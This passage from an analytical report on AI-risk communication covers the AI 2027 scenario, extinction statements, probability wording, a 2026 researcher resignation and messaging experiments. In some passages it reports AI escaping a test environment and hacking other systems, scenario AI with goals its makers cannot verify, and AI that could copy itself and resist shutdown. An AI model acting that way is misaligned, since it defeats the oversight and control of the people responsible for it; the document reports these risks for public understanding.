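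The film's effect on Reagan is hard to isolate because so much else happened that autumn. On 1 September the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. In early November NATO rehearsed the steps leading to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which Soviet leaders may have mistaken for real preparations. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Lessons from Reagan 1983 war scare* (2013), this scare led Reagan to conclude that Soviet leaders might fear the West more than he had realised. In his diary entry for 18 November, he mentioned Soviet fears of attack and a "most sobering" briefing that day on the American plan for nuclear war. He had asked for that plan in October 1981, long before he saw the film.

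Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, and he ordered faster work on the missile defence programme he had announced that March. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning a whole class of missiles in 1987, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. According to a popular story, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the later diplomacy, but Meyer said in 2010 that there had been no such telegram.

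The film may still have mattered to Reagan, for instance by making the briefing or the war scare more vivid to him. But nobody can observe what he would have thought or done if he hadn't watched it that October weekend.

### Building *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027, published in April 2025, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that they aimed to make the story as plausible as possible for the amount of detail it contained. This is more modest than aiming to describe the most likely future, since every added detail makes the whole story less probable, however convincing it sounds.

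AI 2027 was written one period at a time, by asking what would happen next, until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process started again. The scenario also draws on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people, in which each player takes a role, such as a company or a government, and pursues its interests. It comes with separate forecasts of computing power, the date at which AI could automate coding, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might acquire and the security of AI companies.

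The two endings diverge in the autumn of 2027, when the fictional American company OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using a system called Agent-4. Agent-4 makes the company's AI research fifty times faster, but staff don't know whether it shares their goals. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of its AI, and if it stops, it may lose its two-month lead over a Chinese competitor. The writers first finished the ending in which the company carries on, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

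Kokotajlo already had a record of dated, checkable predictions. *AI 2027* points out that his 2021 scenario, written more than a year before ChatGPT, anticipated American controls on chip exports, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. It also concedes that he got many things wrong. A good record is a reason to take a forecaster seriously, but most of those successes concern the next few years of a visible trend, so they are weaker evidence of what an AI more capable than its makers would do.

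### Who read it

*AI 2027* spread quickly among people interested in policy. By 15 April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland were discussing it on the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, noted that it had already attracted a lot of attention. Kokotajlo told Sun, in *Daniel Kokotajlo*, that the team hoped to inspire many others to write scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, which works on European policy, consulted existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, when writing its own.

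Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027". When Douthat raised the possibility of pausing AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too. In the scenario's darker ending, OpenBrain continues development because of the same fear. Like Reagan, Vance could take a warning seriously and still find in it a reason to continue, although his worry about China may not have come from the scenario.

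Reaching people like Vance was a lesser aim. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo said the team's first priority was being correct and its second was explaining the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. Targeting particular powerful groups was "maybe third priority", although the team does talk to people in government and to both parties.

A reader replied that someone who really expected a catastrophe within a few years would be founding a campaign group and lobbying Congress. Kokotajlo answered that his skill is in predicting the future and that other people would do advocacy better. He also complained that some critics accuse him of panicking and others of not panicking enough. His division of labour is reasonable, and it makes forecasters less tempted to slant their forecasts for effect. But it depends on other people taking up the advocacy soon enough for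 policymakers to act on the forecasts.

### Criticism, replies and changed dates

The title of AI 2027 led many readers to take it as a confident prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo replied on the blog that the team had always given a spread of probabilities and that its medians were later than 2027. His own was 2028, and he recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can be later than the most likely single year. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 20% chance and 2029 a 15% chance, and spread the remaining 40% over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be 2029, and there would be a 75% chance that the event comes after 2027.

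So the title was defensible as the name of one likely path. But the reader was right that the communication isn't working if so many people misunderstand the number. Most people who hear of a scenario never read past its title, and this title gives the year without the range of uncertainty around it.

Other critics went after the calculations. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal examined the model that produced the date for automated coding. It uses time horizons, meaning the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that an AI can complete about 80% of the time. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time for all the doublings, even infinitely many, is limited:

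6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within five years, whether it starts at a minute or a day. The starting point still affects when AI reaches a given level before then, but much less than one would expect. Titotal objected that the assumption of shrinking doubling times largely determined the result and had little evidence behind it.

Lifland accepted some of the technical criticisms and changed the model, but he defended the general shape of the curve. An AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than steady doubling. This is a fair argument that doubling times will eventually shrink, but it doesn't show that they have already started to or that 10% is the right figure, and the forecast date depends on both.

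Some critics rejected the scenario format itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario narrative masquerading as forecasting, according to a reader on the project's blog, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought it should have gone to an academic journal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the public argument about it was the peer review. Kokotajlo answered that prestige is not what he is best placed to supply, and that eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio already say the risks are real. Their statements support the general warning but not the scenario's dates.

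A hardware engineer objected to the same blog, thinking the writers had confused software with the physical world. The engineer argued that robots improve one prototype at a time and that nobody can double a chip factory's output in a year. In the scenario, superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) directs the work, and governments help it convert existing factories, much as car makers switched to building bombers in the Second World War. The disagreement is about how much faster construction can go with better planning, and the wartime example shows only that people can convert factories quickly to make products they already know how to make.

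In December 2025, the writers published a new version of their model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In the spring of 2026, they moved their estimates earlier.

The predictions in AI 2027 have a mixed record so far. The scenario expected AI agents to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score that summer was about 75%. In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on those it could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an AI that codes better than any person would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in March 2028 instead of March 2027. This estimate assumes a constant pace, however, and the scenario's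 central claim is that progress will speed up.

At least one kind of event happened earlier than in the scenario. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that a model could survive and copy itself if it escaped. By the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems. The two events are only loosely comparable, because escaping from a test is easier than surviving independently afterwards. The scenario's most important claims, about AI taking over AI research and acquiring its own goals, concern 2027 and later, so as of December 2026 nobody can judge whether they are right.

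### Testing policies against a story

A scenario can also be useful to the people who write it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the plan makes things better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government in the story is acting in its own interest. The project believes many plans fail this test. The table gives simplified versions of its examples.

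| Plan | What the writer runs into |
|---|---|
| Develop AGI democratically, with many nations | There may be nothing behind the phrase except approval of democracy |
| Retrain workers who lose their jobs, as in earlier waves of automation | AI may soon be able to do the new jobs as well |
| Beat China to AGI | The United States wins by a year, with no plan for using that year |
| Sign an international safety agreement | Countries that would otherwise be racing look for ways to break out |
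| Agree on a pause with China | Much of the technology for checking that both sides have paused doesn't exist |
| Make AI companies liable for harm | OpenBrain still has to choose between an AI it can't trust and losing its lead |

The row on a pause comes from the project's own work. While writing a scenario about what the American government should do, the team realised that its planned agreement needed better verification technology. It revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its real policy priorities too. This is a single, self-reported example, but it shows that writing a scenario can change a plan before the public has read the scenario.

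A plan that passes the test may still be bad. The project compares the exercise to asking a building firm for blueprints, which help a client reject unrealistic bids but don't oblige the client to accept the rest. A plan can also fail the test because the story describes the wrong danger. Liability looks useless in a race between OpenBrain and its Chinese competitor, but it might help a lot if the main danger is criminals misusing AI. If the story is written out, people who disagree about liability can at least see that they disagree about the danger and not about the law.

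One reader objected that governments don't reliably follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs. The project replied that a plan may depend on a leader acting irrationally as long as its writer says so and explains why the leader probably will.

The project also lists drawbacks. Writers can become more confident merely because they have been specific, and attached to one future because they have imagined it in such detail. Writing that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability" is awkward in a story, so readers can't tell which parts the writers are sure of. Busy officials may not read the story at all. People testing their own plans can also write a story that favours those plans. Having an opponent write it, or playing it out with people who want the plan to fail, would be a harder test.

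Presenting several scenarios is safer than presenting one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five futures. It leaves new British policies out of all five so that officials can add a proposal and see what it would change. GO-Science first used this method in a 2023 set of scenarios, so the government did not get the idea from *AI 2027*.

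### Reach, anecdotes and comparison groups

Audience figures show only how many people a scenario could have affected directly. An anecdote can establish a little more. Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him and that he did not read it as an argument for a freeze, because he wrote the entry at the time and had no obvious reason to pretend. But it can't show what he would have done if he hadn't seen the film.

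Researchers could measure a scenario's effect on public beliefs without keeping anyone away from it. They could choose people at random and invite half of them to read it. Suppose 60% of the invited people read it, compared with 10% of the rest, and the invited group's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 2 percentage points higher. The invitation got an extra 50% of the group to read the scenario, so reading it raised those people's estimates by an average of about 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 percentage points. This works only if the invitation changes beliefs solely by getting people to read, and if readers don't pass the story on to the other group. Schofield and Pavelchak's results suggest that readers would pass on a famous scenario.

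Researchers could test how a scenario affects legislative staff by briefing a random half of a few hundred staff this month and the other half next month, then comparing what the two groups do in between. Presidents and the handful of officials who would decide whether to pause AI development are too few for such an experiment.

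## What does a short, exact statement gain and lose?

Critics could attack any step in *AI 2027*, but the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 has no chain of steps to attack. Its main clause is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the rest names pandemics and nuclear war as other dangers that deserve the same treatment. Bailey, in *Top AI Researchers and CEOs Warn against 'Risk of Extinction'*, quotes a news report that attributes the statement's 22-word length to a wish to make it as widely acceptable as possible. The signatories listed on the center's *Statement on AI Risk* page include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a member of Congress, Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. They would probably never have agreed on a page of argument about how AI might kill everyone.

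According to the preamble, the organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously. Winning over doubters by argument is not among the stated aims. Experts have common knowledge of their worry when each knows that the others worry, and that the others know it too. A researcher who expects ridicule may stay silent even in a department where all their colleagues share their worry, and a list of eminent names can end that silence without any argument. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the sentence, expresses the related hope of moving the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.

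But the sentence leaves out most of what a doubter would ask about. It doesn't describe how AI could cause extinction, so readers can't tell whether to picture a rogue system or a terrorist using a chatbot. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign alongside someone who puts it at 50%. One signatory could take "mitigating" to mean more research, while another could take it to mean a complete halt to AI development.

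Critics immediately asked for the detail that the one-sentence statement left out. A professor of AI argued in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that such wording was bound to create alarm and that the people who wrote it should clarify their concerns. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he was asking people he respected how AI could cause human extinction. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, emailed CBS MoneyWatch a list of ways this could happen, including AI-designed bioweapons, but the list was not in the statement itself.

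The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement was still too long for a headline, so the center headed its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement compares how much priority the risks deserve, but the headline compares the risks themselves. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is less likely than nuclear war, but far more neglected, could sign the statement and reject the headline.

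### Who agrees, and why others don't

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the sentence to 2,407 American adults in June 2023 and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. (Kestin and Soares later reused the wording in their Harvard survey.) Respondents could agree without committing to anything, though. In the same poll, about 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all about AI's effects in their daily lives, and the organisation cautioned that people who agree may still oppose specific policies.

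Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the comments of those who disagreed. The most common objection, in 36% of comments, was that other problems mattered more. Many people objected to the comparison, and one wrote "It's not nuclear war bad". So the half of the sentence that conveys how serious the risk is also gave people a reason to disagree with the statement. Some of them might still support action on AI, since they were rejecting how its risk was ranked against other problems.

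The missing mechanism seems to have mattered less often. About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not a threat yet. Another 9% thought people would stay in control of it, and one respondent admitted not understanding why nobody could just shut the computer off. Answering that would take an explanation, which the 22-word statement doesn't give. Only 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction, fewer than campaigners' frequent worries about *Terminator* would suggest. However, respondents volunteered these reasons in a text box, and an explanation might not have changed their minds.

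### Adding a demand

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a second short statement. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the wording as "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists widely agree that the work would be safe and under control and the public strongly supports going ahead. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an unequivocal demand for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause that a 2023 open letter requested.

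The demand makes the statement harder for some people to sign. The head of a company trying to build superintelligence could sign the 2023 sentence without changing any plans, but could hardly sign this one. The statement is easier for others to sign because the demand doesn't mention extinction. The institute's list of concerns starts with lost jobs, followed by civil liberties, dignity and national security, and only then extinction, so someone who finds extinction absurd can sign because of jobs. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the supporters, along with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

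Public support is harder to measure. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post sharing the announcement, gave figures from the accompanying poll. In that poll, 64% felt that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But "until it is proven safe" is gentler than "prohibition". In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results are compatible, since a country could ban superintelligence and keep developing other AI. A respondent who has never heard the word "superintelligence" may not see the difference, and the demand doesn't define the word.

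Support from both left and right among the signatories did not mean that the two sides were equally worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026.

### "Likely", "unlikely" and "could"

Neither statement contains a probability. A writer can add one in words or as a number, but people can mean very different odds by the same words. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

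The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, tried to solve the problem by defining its probability words numerically. In its reports "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each conveyed. The participants' answers differed from the definitions even when they could consult them.

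Budescu and colleagues later repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers who saw only the words gave answers too close to 50%, understating what the panel called very likely and overstating what it called very unlikely. Readers who also saw the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", came closer to the panel's meaning and distinguished the terms better across the samples. In an American survey, adding the range helped regardless of what people already believed about climate change, although those beliefs affected how they read the words alone.

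The panel's vocabulary is poorly suited to describing extinction risk. A 15% chance of everyone dying would be "unlikely", a word most people use for things they can ignore. "Could" is too vague because it covers every probability above zero, so one writer may use it to mean one in a million and another to mean nine in ten.

Pollsters have the same problem. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities used a scale of words and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June 2023 it asked for a percentage chance by the year 2100, and the median answer was 15%. Only about 13% of people would have picked exactly zero. Either many people call a 15% chance "not at all likely" or they were guessing, and Rethink Priorities warned that the answers could depend heavily on the question. A single summary figure can also mislead, since the average answer was 26% but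 the most common was about 1%.

How worried the public appears also depends on the words pollsters choose. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% of 3,008 voters called extinction from AI "likely" in May and June 2026, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. In September, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, though, because one of the most widely read warnings about AI appeared between the polls.

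### A warning becomes a deadline

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reproduces his first post on X, which accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post gave no date or probability. Later in the thread, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). This is a claim about what other people believe could happen. The period is three or four years, depending on whether the decade ends with 2029 or 2030.

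Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

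Within two days, headline writers had altered almost every part of this:

- Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, quotes Coxon correctly in the article, but the headline stretches his three or four years to ten.
- Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, has a headline that gives a specific year and turns Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs into his own claim.
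- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, keeps Hubinger's ten years but drops "more than", which had left room for any figure from 11% upwards.
- Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, joins Hubinger's number to Coxon's date and credits Coxon with both.

The last of these is a forecast that neither of them had posted. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* points out that Hubinger's period was longer than Coxon's. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 1 − 0.9^0.43, or 4.4%, which is less than half the figure in Chen's headline. Hubinger may well not think the risk is spread evenly, but we can't infer from his ten-year figure alone what he would say about 2030.

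Other retellings changed the outcome. An Associated Press report, published by Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), said that some people in AI development believe it could "threaten human life", a much milder claim than that it could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Christiano thinks most people could die if that happened, but loss of control and extinction are still different events with different probabilities.

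Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that each step between a dangerous capability and the end of humanity needs its own argument, and that naming a precise year doesn't make the evidence more precise. Davila Montenegro also asks editors to keep words such as "could" in headlines and to explain whether a probability is somebody's judgement or the result of a specified model. Hubinger's "I personally think" showed that the probability was a personal judgement, but none of the four headlines kept the phrase.

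### What the number gained

By Forlini's count, Coxon's thread had over 150 million views as of 10 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post about resigning from Anthropic. Leike had made nearly the same complaint as Coxon.

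Hubinger's public agreement, as a serving Anthropic employee, was probably more newsworthy than his number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once he backed it. Coxon's posts contained no number and reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Hinton had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20% long before without a comparable reaction. The audience had changed too. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked another company that summer, and Lichtenberg adds that most Americans had turned against new data centres. He also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are not evidence for or against a risk of extinction.

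The number gave people something to repeat, but they understood it differently from the researchers who use such figures. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outside, people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public is right in one respect, because a person who is deeply unsure and settles on 10% still thinks the chance is 10%, and nobody should board an aircraft with those odds. But Hubinger's remark about present models was lost, and without it a reader could easily conclude that the chatbot on their phone might kill them.

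Reporters also complained that Coxon gave them too little to work with. Forlini wanted documents, named projects and proposed laws, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting". The criticism is fair about evidence, since he published no examples of negligence, but less fair about remedies. The Rundown AI reports that he called for a coordinated slowdown and perhaps a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, finds a more specific argument in his posts, that the safety work is real but can't withstand the pressure of the race, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* also treats the race as the central issue, but that argument spread much less widely than "kill us all".

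The explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe also came late. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* reports that by the following night Coxon was telling CNN he feared AI being used to "make itself more intelligent". A week after the resignation, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) was still addressing the question Andrew Ng had asked in 2023, whether such a catastrophe could happen, "And if so, how?"

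### The November campaign

In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the agency Don't Panic launched "Do Not Accept", an advertising campaign that presents superintelligence as a set of terms and conditions the public never agreed to. Cinema screenings and outdoor advertising were planned in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objects that the campaign's video asserts that superintelligence threatens everything we love without giving any reason to believe it. Almost everyone already thinks extinction would be bad, rcc argues, so an emotional appeal about extinction persuades them of nothing new. They need to know how superintelligence is linked to extinction, but the video doesn't define superintelligence, and some viewers may confuse it with President Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Viewers have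 to visit the website to get the argument.

Another user, Caleb Biddulph, replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of AI killing everyone from *The Terminator*. He thought that many people respond better to emotion first and explanation later, and that the movement already has enough material for people who enjoy arguments. Seth Herd added that the basic idea of something smarter than you that doesn't always do what you want is intuitive, and that a lack of advertisements suggests nobody cares much.

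They disagree about what viewers already believe, and none of the three had data on the video's effects. The polls support Biddulph on familiarity, since by September most Americans said they were concerned about human survival. But people can know a story without thinking it applies to real software. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots. The people who told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that AI only does what its programmers tell it to do would not have learned otherwise from *The Terminator*. An advertisement like this one probably works best as a reminder to people who are already worried.

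### Which claims survive compression

A claim about who believes something can be quoted alone without losing much. "The head of OpenAI signed this" is short, anyone can check it, and it stays true when a reporter cuts the rest of the paragraph. Demands can also be quoted alone, provided people know what the key word means. But both depend on trust or prior agreement. A list of signatories won't persuade a listener who suspects the warning is a sales pitch.

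A probability estimate will be quoted accurately only if its parts stay together. Hubinger gave a number, a period and a condition about future systems, and he said the estimate was his own, but he spread these over several sentences, and headline writers used only the parts they needed. He could have written "I'd put it above 10% over the next ten years, nearly all of it from AI that doesn't exist yet". This is twice as long as the sentence in which he gave his estimate, but it would be harder to quote misleadingly.

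Anyone who assumes that people can switch AI off needs an explanation of how it could kill everyone. The explanation doesn't have to be a scenario with dates and characters, and three sentences might be enough: companies are trying to build AI that improves itself; nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI much more capable than people does what they want; and such a system could copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. A campaign aimed at strangers therefore has good reason to include these claims, but the organisers of the 2023 statement had good reason to leave them out, because each one gives potential signatories something to dispute.

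## Which messages about AI risk change beliefs in experiments?

People who study AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

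Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments on 1 February 2024 (3,000 Americans), 21 May (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and 13 June (4,800 Americans). Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

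The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. When the June participants answered on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

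The capability question was ambiguous because it asked for the likelihood that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't might give the same answer as someone who expects it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the February experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

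Extinction headlines did not consistently make people less worried about AI's present harms. In February, readers of these headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In May, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction, but rated the harms as slightly more likely. In June, with the largest sample, neither the impact rating nor the likelihood rating clearly changed.

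Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about AI's present harms. In June, people in all four groups still thought those harms were more likely than existential ones. This fits the ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs and children ranked first and messages about extinction ranked last.

But some of the critics' complaint is that extinction warnings take newspaper space, research money and legislators' time from other dangers, and the experiments could not test that. A participant can raise their ratings of two dangers at once, but an editor who gives the front page to extinction can't also give it to facial recognition. The experiments also date from early 2024. Most people have since come across an extinction warning, so five more headlines might have less effect now.

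Reading a single sentence about AI's dangers can slightly lower support for developing it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 research note, reports an experiment in a nationally representative online survey. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read that it might bring many dangers and even end humanity, 59% among those who read that it might solve many of the world's problems, and 58% among those who read neither. Showing some participants pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference. That is mildly reassuring for campaigners who worry about *Terminator* imagery, although people who know the film may think of it without seeing a picture.

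### Stories with a victim

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a more direct test of vividness, which Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. The researchers used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT to draft short stories about four risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe how many people were affected. 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern before and after.

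All the stories raised concern, and those with a single victim raised it more. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.06 points on the rating scale, so choosing a single victim mattered much less than the post's title might suggest. Both the text and the regression results have the single-victim stories as more vivid. A figure caption in one copy of the post has them as less vivid, which is almost certainly a mistake.

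Vividness appeared to explain most of the difference. Once the researchers adjusted for how vivid readers found the story and how controllable the risk seemed, the effect of reading about a single victim fell to 0.02 points, which could easily have been chance. But the researchers randomized which victims people read about, not how vivid they found the story. Readers whose worry came from something else in the story may have called it vivid because it worried them.

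The most compelling story was about an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only hypothetical one of the four, which suggests that a story can work even if the danger isn't already in the news. One commenter doubted that the result carries over to extinction, because scenarios specific enough to be vivid seem to backfire. The commenter offered no data, and the experiment can't resolve the question because none of its stories ended with everyone dead. It also measured how concerned people were, not how likely they thought the danger was. The post includes the caveat that vividness can go too far, as it may have done for nuclear power in the TV series *Chernobyl*.

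### Stories about the reader

A reader can also be the victim in the story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about a future event as if it had happened to them, suggesting the next few words whenever they pause. In one experiment, with 1,007 American adults, some used the system this way for about six minutes to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894 people, some used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

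The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read a fixed story on the same subject or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They then measured how close the risk felt to participants and how much participants supported policies to deal with it. The table gives the personal story's advantage in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Subject | Compared with a fixed story | Compared with unrelated writing |
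|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the risk | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness of the risk | Satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy support | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy support | Satellite attack | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the first column of figures from the second gives a rough estimate of the effect of the fixed stories alone. These competently written stories about someone else made the risk feel closer by about 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellites, but they hardly changed policy support (about −0.06 and 0.13, respectively).

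Personal stories did better, but it isn't clear why they affected policy support so much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect because satellite security is less partisan. They had also replaced the two policy questions with seven more sensitive ones, so part of the difference could come from the measurement. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The fixed story about science funding followed a girl whom a new therapy had cured of cancer, so it differed from the story of a delayed appointment in plot as well as in whose life it described.

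People who knew little about the subject changed their views more. In the science experiment, policy support hardly changed among those who were more familiar with the issue. The increase in how close people felt to the issue also came mostly from those at the bottom of the scale, so the main change was that fewer people felt it had nothing to do with them. Many people know little about extinction risk or feel distant from it, but neither experiment was about AI risk, and a day without satellite navigation is much easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

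### Arguments and counterarguments

The research group AI Impacts wrote ten arguments that AI is risky and ran four polls in 2024 to see how the American public would react to them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the polls, which had about 570 participants, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and then gave their estimate again. An eleventh argument, included as a control, claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

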